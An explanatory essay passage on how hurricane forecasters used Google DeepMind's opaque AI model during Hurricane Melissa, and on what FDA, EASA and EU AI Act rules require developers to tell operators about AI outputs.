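On the morning of 24 October, in *Discussion Number 13*, Papin was more uncertain about when Melissa would strengthen than whether it would. A day later, in *Discussion Number 17*, Papin was still "not ready to forecast that intensity yet", meaning Category 5, because the track was uncertain. The center forecasts in steps of 5 knots, so 135 knots was the highest forecast Papin could make below Category 5. By 5 am on 26 October, when Berg wrote *Discussion Number 20*, Melissa's winds had increased by 50 knots in a day and the official forecast had reached Category 5.

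The center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) places the landfall near New Hope, in south-western Jamaica, on 28 October, with winds of 185 mph (160 knots). According to WeatherNation's *Anniversary*, the center's final analysis raised the storm's peak to 190 mph and counted 95 deaths. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* puts the damage in Jamaica at a preliminary $8.8 billion.

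Accounts written afterwards make the forecasts look more certain than the discussions issued at the time. Reinhart, a forecaster at the center, credits the model with nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. But a little over two days before landfall, Berg's discussion still forecast that Melissa would reach Jamaica as a Category 4. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) puts the model's confidence in a Category 5 landfall at 80% five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. Papin counted about 40 of 50 members, or 80%, three days ahead. The company may have used a different run or counted differently.

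It is also hard to know how much the warning depended on DeepMind's model. On 23 October, some physical models predicted a stronger hurricane than the official forecast did, so the center might have forecast a Category 4 without help from AI.

### The reasons forecasters gave in public

Papin relied openly on the model's past accuracy. In the discussion of 25 October, he gave weight to the track forecasts from DeepMind and from ECMWF's AI model because they had been the most accurate of the season so far. He also described DeepMind's ensemble mean, the average of the 50 members, as one of the season's best guides to intensity. He discounted the GFS, which had been an outlier to the east since the storm formed.

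Forecasters also cited agreement between different kinds of model. In *Discussion Number 22*, Papin supported the 140-knot forecast with both the DeepMind ensemble and HAFS-B, a regional physical model that showed Melissa striking Jamaica as a Category 5.

The discussions are mostly about the storm itself. In *Discussion Number 14*, Papin reported that the shear had fallen from 25 to 15 knots in a day, that the sea surface was at 30 to 31°C and that the storm's structure had improved dramatically. Aircraft radar later showed that the storm's upper and lower parts were lining up. These are standard reasons to expect a hurricane to strengthen, and a meteorologist could have checked them without knowing anything about DeepMind's model.

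None of discussions 1, 2, 10, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 25 mentions how DeepMind's network arrives at its forecasts. The center didn't have that information. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says researchers are still studying why a model produced its answer, and that a fuller account may be a few years away. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own".

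The track record was especially important because a second AI model disagreed. Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that ECMWF's AI ensemble did not capture the storm's intensification at all, though some members of ECMWF's physical ensemble did. Both AI models were opaque, and general trust or distrust of AI models would not have helped a forecaster choose between them. But their records on intensity were very different. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) describes ECMWF's AI model as worse in 2025 than a simple forecast from climatology.

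Training data may explain some of that difference. Google DeepMind trained its model on specialised records of extreme cyclones as well as on global weather. Hogsett notes that most AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather such as ERA5, which made the storms in the GraphCast experiments far too weak. Documentation of a model's training data is therefore enough to give a forecaster reason to expect that a model trained only on such reconstructions will underestimate intensity.

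### How the model verified

The center published its official figures for the season in March 2026. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares models on identical sets of forecasts. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic and excludes the first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

| | Track error, 1 day (nautical miles) | 3 days | 5 days | Intensity error, 1 day (knots) | 3 days | 5 days |
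|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31 | 81 | 169 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind ensemble mean | 26 | 67 | 173 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HAFS-A (regional physical) | 45 | 107 | 180 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| ECMWF physical model | 38 | 103 | 175 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| GFS | 46 | 129 | 362 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |

At three days, DeepMind's track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, and the two had the same intensity error. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind beat the official track forecast by more, with a five-day error of 87 nautical miles against the official 112. But its intensity forecasts there were worse than the official ones at every lead time.

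Reinhart reports that DeepMind's track forecast for Melissa was as good as the official one or slightly better, but that the official intensity forecast beat every model up to four days ahead. The forecasters therefore improved on the models' intensity forecasts, unlike the anaesthetists, who would have done better by copying their model.

The center has not yet published its verification for 2026. Lowry reports unofficial figures, compiled by Franklin up to 6 September, in which DeepMind's five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% across the Atlantic and Pacific, while its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The figures provide little evidence about strong Atlantic storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane that season, and WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that it formed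 in October, after the period the figures cover.

In October 2025, Papin had only the results from earlier that season and the testing that Hogsett says came before operational use, so these final figures could not have justified a forecast. If Melissa had stayed weak, the forecast would have been wrong, but the reasons for it would have been equally good. KVIA reports that Hogsett and a representative of Google DeepMind both warned against judging the model by a single storm.

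### Explaining the model and justifying the warning

An explanation of DeepMind's forecast would describe how the 50 members followed from the model's inputs. A justification for telling Jamaicans to prepare has to give the chance of a dangerous hurricane, the evidence for that chance, and what people could lose by preparing and by not preparing. Forecasters can have either one without the other. Scientists wrote the equations that the GFS solves, but its average track error at five days was 362 nautical miles, so knowing the equations was no reason to follow it. Nobody could explain DeepMind's output, but forecasters had good evidence that it was usually close.

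The step from a probability to an action follows the rule behind the flood-barrier example. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. If nobody acts, there is a probability *p* of losing *L*, the part of the damage that acting would have prevented. The average cost of not acting is therefore *pL*, and it pays to act when

$$pL>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a port can spend $2 million securing its cranes and boats, and so avoid $40 million of damage if a hurricane strikes. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 2/40, or 5%. A model gives a 4% chance. Taken at face value, that makes the expected loss 0.04 × $40 million = $1.6 million, less than the cost of preparing. But if hurricanes have struck after 9% of the model's 4% forecasts in similar situations, the expected loss is $3.6 million, and the port should prepare, whatever an attribution map shows about the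 inputs behind the 4%.

The 9% is an estimate. If it comes from 9 strikes in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. The port should still act on its best estimate, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, but a few more seasons of data could change the answer.

An explanation matters to the port only if it moves the probability that the port should believe from one side of 5% to the other. For example, suppose that in a quarter of those past cases the attribution map showed heavy reliance on a suspect input.

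| Attribution map | Share of past cases | Hurricane followed | Expected loss if the port waits | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 11% | $4.4 million | Prepare |
| Reliance on a suspect input | 25% | 3% | $1.2 million | Wait |

The overall rate is still 9%. Preparing every time costs $2 million per case, while preparing only when the map is normal costs an average of 0.75 × $2 million + 0.25 × $1.2 million = $1.8 million. The map therefore saves $200,000 per case in this example. Correcting the 4% to 9% saved $1.6 million, because it changed the port's choice from waiting to preparing. If hurricanes had followed 9% of the time with either kind of map, the map would have been worth nothing to the port. Somebody has to keep a record of maps and outcomes to find out whether the rates differ.

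A reason for the models' output did affect the forecast for Melissa on the evening of 24 October. The latest guidance had lower peak winds, and in *Discussion Number 15*, Beven attributed this mainly to models that took the storm near or over Jamaica, where it would weaken. The official track kept Melissa at sea for at least three days, so Beven left the forecast peak at 135 knots.

A made-up example shows why this reasoning is sound. Suppose half of the model runs cross Jamaica early and 20% of those reach Category 5, compared with 70% of the runs that stay at sea. Overall, 45% of the runs reach Category 5. A forecaster with good reason to think there is a 90% chance that the storm will stay at sea should put the chance of Category 5 at 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. Beven's explanation linked one part of the models' output to another, and anyone could check it against a map of the forecast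 tracks without seeing inside any model.

Some disagreements about the probability don't affect the decision. On 27 October, in *Discussion Number 25*, Beven wrote that there was "no practical difference" between a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall, because both bring catastrophic wind damage. On 23 October, without waiting for the higher category, the center had urged people in Jamaica to finish their preparations quickly, largely because such a slow storm would bring days of rain.

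The simple rule treats each forecast as a separate decision, but a government that orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again pays more than once and may lose the public's trust. Lowry explains that the center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. To use the rule, someone must also set *C* and *L*, including a value for lives, and a forecast model can't supply those figures. In Jamaica, local officials, not US forecasters, had to decide whom to evacuate.

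### Is a good record enough?

Philosophers, writing mostly about medicine, have debated whether reliability can justify relying on an opaque system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, while treatments with a persuasive theory behind them have sometimes turned out to be useless or harmful. London would therefore require rigorous evidence that a system is accurate in a particular use, but not an explanation of how it works.

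Durán and Jongsma, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), defend a similar view, which they call *computational reliabilism*. On this view, people are justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for that can include validation, robustness tests, a history of successful use and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma regard a trustworthy result as necessary but not sufficient for a justified medical decision, so the doctor still has to work out which action is desirable for the patient. In the cost-loss rule, reliability supports the estimate of *p* but not the values of *C* and *L*.

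Papin's reasons fit this account well. The hurricane center also measured the model's errors itself and compared them with the errors in its own forecasts, which gives the record more weight than a developer's figures would have.

Others think people are owed more than reliability. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people need to understand the rules behind decisions about them in order to defend their own interests. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants but refuses someone a loan because their recorded income is wrong. The model's overall accuracy doesn't help that person, who can't correct the record without learning that income was the reason. The applicant can reasonably demand an explanation of the model because it would show them what to contest.

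This argument is strong for loans but weaker for hurricanes. A forecast for the south coast of Jamaica doesn't depend on anyone's personal file, and within days everyone can see whether it was right. Residents told to leave home may still want to contest the order. They could ask why it covers their valley and not the next one, whether officials counted a week's lost wages among the costs, or how often such warnings have been false alarms. Officials would have to answer by justifying the order, and a map of the humidity that influenced DeepMind's network would not help residents.

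Residents may also have a complaint about fairness that average accuracy figures don't show. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect, which they attribute to extra observations, such as those from aircraft. Aircraft flew into Melissa repeatedly, but people in a country that gets fewer flights might receive worse forecasts from the same models. They would need verification figures for their own region to find out.

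### When the record is thin

The reliability view is hardest to apply to storms like Melissa, because they are so rare. Two other Atlantic hurricanes, Erin and Humberto, reached Category 5 earlier in 2025. Even if DeepMind's model had forecast both perfectly, that would be weak evidence of its reliability, because a model whose Category 5 forecasts came true only half the time would get both right one time in four. To be 95% confident that such forecasts fail less than 5% of the time, forecasters would need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. At three Category 5 storms a year, the unusually high Atlantic count for 2025, that would take about 20 years.

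Forecasters can find more cases by looking at a broader group. Cangialosi and colleagues counted 23 episodes of rapid intensification in the 2025 Atlantic season, and there were hundreds of forecasts of all kinds. But good results for ordinary storms may not carry over to extreme ones. They did not for the early AI model whose developers had removed strong cyclones from its training data. Similarly, the good record of ECMWF's AI model on tracks did not indicate how well it would forecast intensity.

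In October 2025, forecasters filled part of this gap with their understanding of the atmosphere. Warm water and weak wind shear favour a stronger hurricane whether or not the record contains many similar storms. Physical models apply the same equations to an unprecedented storm as to an ordinary one, though their grids may be too coarse to represent the storm's core. Hogsett also values having both physical and machine-learning models because they make different kinds of error.

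Agreement between models is weaker evidence when their errors have a common source. Two models that each give a false alarm in 30% of cases will both be wrong in 9% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 30% if the errors all come from the same faulty starting analysis. Shared errors are a realistic worry for intense hurricanes. Magnusson and Prates report that once Melissa had intensified, ECMWF's analyses and forecasts of its central pressure were wrong by around 60 hPa, even though aircraft had measured the storm well.

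Physical understanding can mislead too. On 21 October, Cangialosi and Bucci cited shear and dry air when they forecast winds of 70 knots for the morning of 26 October. The shear did hold Melissa back for several days, but by that morning the winds had reached 120 knots. A forecaster who insisted on a physical argument and ignored the ensemble's record would probably have been slower to raise the forecast. Durán and Jongsma can accept this, since they count expert knowledge among the signs of reliability. Their disagreement with people who demand understanding is then narrower than it appears, and concerns whether those people need to understand the storm or the network.

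Understanding the network could still help with a rare event. Success with other storms would be better evidence about Melissa if the members that reached Category 5 did so because of warm water and falling shear than if they relied on the storm's position and the time of year. An explanation that showed which of these the members relied on would be a good reason to raise or lower the probability. Nobody has produced such an explanation for DeepMind's hurricane model, and experiments on other networks have found that some forecast accurately while responding to their inputs in unphysical ways. Until someone does, aircraft measurements and a second, physical model are safer ways to check an extreme forecast.

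Developers also replace models before enough extreme storms have occurred to test them. In September 2026, Google's website already showed forecasts from an experimental 64-member version, but the record Papin cited belongs to its 50-member predecessor.

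## Rules in medicine, aviation and EU law on what an operator must be told

The forecasters who tracked Melissa decided for themselves how much they needed to know about DeepMind's model. In US medicine, European aviation and EU law more broadly, lawmakers and regulators have started to specify what developers must tell the people who use such systems. A rule could require developers to explain how the model works, show evidence that it is reliable, or give reasons for the decision made using its output. The existing texts mix these requirements, and they differ most in how they handle cases where the operator has only minutes to act.

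### The US test of independent review

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must offer recommendations to a professional. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

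An opaque model that fails the test remains under device regulation rather than being banned, and its developer may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. The law lets developers avoid this oversight if doctors can do the checking themselves.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, recommends that developers tell doctors the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, its inputs and how good the data must be. Developers should also summarize in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that doctors can judge whether those results apply to their own patients. For each patient, doctors should also see relevant details and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

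Most of this is evidence of reliability, but the FDA also wants some account of the model. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and gave doctors a summary of its performance. The program still fails the test because doctors can't see which information it took from the patient's record, how the training cases were spread across clinics and kinds of patient, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A developer might use SHAP to identify those variables, though a doctor would then need to know the baseline to interpret them.

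The FDA treats software that issues urgent alerts as a medical device, however well the developer explains the alerts. It reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. Software that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA enforcement, but the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours is a device, as is an alarm for sepsis or stroke. On this reading, TREWS would be a device even if its starred measurements explained every alert perfectly.

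The FDA's 2022 guidance had treated urgency as a failure of the third criterion, which concerns recommendations, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. Linking urgency to independent review makes the reason clearer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version accused the FDA of adding conditions not in the statute. The four criteria don't mention time, but the inference is reasonable because an opportunity to review is little use to someone without time for it.

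The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. It is also unsettled. The FDA published one revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it 23 days later with a version that made a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made more than minor changes on 6 January without seeking public comment.

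### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with urgency by changing when the explanation is given. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA separates the needs of people who build, certify or investigate a system from those of the person operating it. Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems* calls the two kinds *development explainability* and *operational explainability*.

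Engineers need more detail than pilots, as an example in Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* shows. A network built to detect aircraft misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. An engineer who learns this can add pictures of cones to the training data. A pilot in flight can't retrain the network and needs to know only whether to trust the detection.

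EASA's concept paper calls for explanations that are clear and unambiguous and help the operator judge whether the proposed action is appropriate. They should suit the operator's expertise and the situation, and the operator should be able to ask for more. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is. Developers have to consider the urgency of the task when deciding when to show each piece of information. An air traffic controller might learn the system's weaknesses in training, see one line of explanation during a conflict between aircraft, and read the rest afterwards. US weather forecasters asked for a similar split between preseason training and time on duty.

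EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but these are not yet general legal duties. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to add them to the rules for each area of aviation.

### Air traffic controllers and three levels of transparency

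The EU-funded MAHALO project tested whether more transparent advice changes how air traffic controllers respond. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. In each conflict, two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to collide. The researchers used these solutions to create three sources of advice. A personal model imitated the individual controller, a group model imitated the controllers as a whole, and an optimised model searched for a safe, efficient route without using their habits as a guide. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received advice from all three.

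The advice was a new heading for one aircraft, shown at one of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest also added a text explanation stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination of two traffic situations, three sources of advice and three levels of transparency.

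Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to more transparent advice. They found no overall effect of transparency on any measure, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In one Italian situation, agreement with the group model's advice rose as transparency increased, but agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell.

The source of the advice mattered more, though not consistently. In one Italian situation, controllers preferred the optimised advice and changed its planned separation by 0.54 nautical miles on average, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In one Swedish situation, controllers liked the optimised advice least. The Swedish version of the model behind the optimised advice gave its advice later and kept the aircraft farther apart, which may explain the difference.

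The researchers suggest that the extra detail helped controllers notice when the system's recommended separation differed from the one they preferred. To examine this, they split each national group in half by how close the controllers' usual separation was to the optimised advice. In one situation with full transparency, the closer half of the Italian group typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

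This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each half had only seven to nine controllers. Seven measures, two countries, two situations and three levels of transparency allow 84 comparisons. About four of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, and the researchers report eleven. Some ratings also had little room to improve. For the personal advice in one Swedish situation, the middle half of the controllers' ratings for understanding already ran from 5 to 6 out of 6 with the line alone.

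Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if that makes them accept it less often. But the experiment can't show whether transparency helps people catch dangerous advice, because the researchers do not report including any. Controllers who changed a safe separation to one they preferred were not correcting an error.

### What the EU AI Act requires

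Three articles of the AI Act cover what people must be able to learn about a *high-risk* system, the Act's term for a system in a listed sensitive use. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or flood agency, the *deployer*. The nurse or duty officer would work for the deployer.

Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may fail. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, "where applicable". That qualifier suggests that a system could comply without a separate explanation method if people can interpret its output another way.

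Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right comes closest to requiring the reasons for an action rather than an account of the model. But the affected person gets the explanation after the decision, and the right doesn't cover high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

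The AI Act's dates changed in 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86 | Apparently 2 August 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 |

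The first date comes from the amended *Article 113* and the second from McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general starting date seems to apply to it. However, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so Article 86 covers almost nothing before then.

### Is a public weather warning high-risk?

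A model behind public weather warnings probably isn't high-risk. Annex III of the Act is a closed list, and weather forecasting isn't on it. The two closest entries are on critical infrastructure and emergency services.

The infrastructure entry covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system can be a safety component if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the user must be an organisation that a member state has identified as critical. Systems that predict sewage overflows affecting drinking water would count, as would systems that link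 water levels to lock management for road traffic when there is a risk of flooding. McCann FitzGerald note that a forecast of power demand used only to optimise a grid would not count if other systems handle safety. A grid controller could therefore rely on such a forecast every day without the protections in Articles 13 and 14.

The entry for emergency services covers systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide who gets help first. The European Commission says it covers a forecasting system only if the developer specifically intends the system to decide when or where to send those services. Identifying flood-prone regions, modelling the spread of a wildfire and monitoring the weather are not covered. The model behind a public warning isn't covered either, because the warning tells residents about a danger but doesn't dispatch emergency services.

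The boundary is hard to apply to systems that help agencies prepare. The Commission classes a wildfire system as high-risk if it predicts the fire's path and clearly recommends where to put staff, even though people make the final decision. But it exempts a system that interprets flood or wildfire data to help prioritise resources, such as firefighters stationed in advance, because analysts and a commander evaluate the result. Both systems help decide where crews should wait, and the difference seems to be whether the software recommends a specific allocation or supplies information for one. A ranked map of towns at risk could reasonably count as either.

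The Commission treats a flood model and a dispatch tool as a single system if an agency connects them and their joint output materially influences where crews go, so the agency can't avoid the rules by dividing the system into parts. A weather service's model could therefore be outside the high-risk rules when it supports a public warning, but part of a high-risk system when another agency builds it into a dispatch tool.

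This reading could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### One flood alert under three sets of rules

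Suppose that at 9 pm a model gives a 30% chance that a river will flood 400 homes by midnight. The duty officer has 20 minutes to decide whether to wake the residents. The river has risen 1.1 metres since 6 pm, and an upstream gauge that the model normally uses stopped sending data at 7:40 pm. The FDA and EASA have no authority over flood alerts, so the table shows how a flood agency might apply their approaches.

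| Rules | What the officer sees at 9 pm | What exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| US independent-review test | Nothing that the test itself prescribes, because the alert is too urgent to qualify | A regulator's review of the model |
| The same test, with a day to decide | The inputs, the missing gauge, the main variables, and a summary of the method and validation | Full validation studies |
| EASA's operational explainability | "30% by midnight. River up 1.1 m since 6 pm. Upstream gauge missing: forecast less reliable." A button opens more detail | Training before the shift and a record for investigators |
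| AI Act, public warning only | Nothing under Articles 13 and 14 | No right to an explanation under Article 86 |
| AI Act, with a tool that also sends rescue crews | Output that the officer can interpret and override | Instructions on accuracy and known failures, and explanations for affected people who qualify under Article 86 |

EASA's approach gives the officer the most useful screen. The officer can read in seconds that a gauge is missing, which is a reason to telephone someone near the river. Under the US test, the officer would also learn about the missing gauge, but only when the decision can wait. For an urgent alert, the officer would have to rely on the regulator having checked how well the model performs when a gauge fails.

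Under the AI Act, a model used only to decide whether to wake 400 households would fall outside Articles 13 and 14, but adding a tool that sends out three rescue boats would bring the whole system under them. This result is odd, but the Act is meant to regulate listed uses, not every use with serious consequences. It therefore does not guarantee an explanation of a flood warning, though the officer's agency may have duties under other laws.

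None of these screens shows the probability at which the officer should wake the residents. If the agency has calculated that waking them is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%, showing that threshold would help the officer more than a longer explanation of the model.

### Explanations that comply but don't help

A critic could object that developers can meet these duties with explanations that nobody can use. A flood agency's lawyers might accept a 90-page manual, a chart of SHAP scores and a warning about automation bias, even if its staff could not use them. The Korean forecasters found their reasons panel hard to understand even though its designers had asked forecasters what they needed. In the hospital studies, visible signs of a model's fault did little to stop clinicians from following it. A duty to explain could even make matters worse if the display takes up time or makes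 a weak forecast look well supported.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires information that deployers can understand, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system. The FDA advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first, avoid overload and, in some cases, test whether users can work with the result. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A developer who supplied only a manual and a chart would arguably break these rules or ignore this advice.

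This reply is right about the wording, but the wording helps only if someone checks. The FDA's advice on usability testing is optional, and testing whether doctors understand a screen doesn't show whether they notice when the software is wrong. A regulator could ask for a test in which operators respond to a mixture of right and wrong alerts, using one display with the explanation and one without. Suppose operators follow half of the wrong alerts without the explanation, and the developer expects the explanation to reduce this to 30%. About 93 decisions on wrong alerts with each display would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, if the decisions were independent. Twenty operators who each saw five wrong alerts per display would make 100 decisions with each, although repeated decisions by the same people provide somewhat less information. The test would also have to count how many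 correct alerts the operators rejected. Otherwise, a display that made them distrust every alert would pass.
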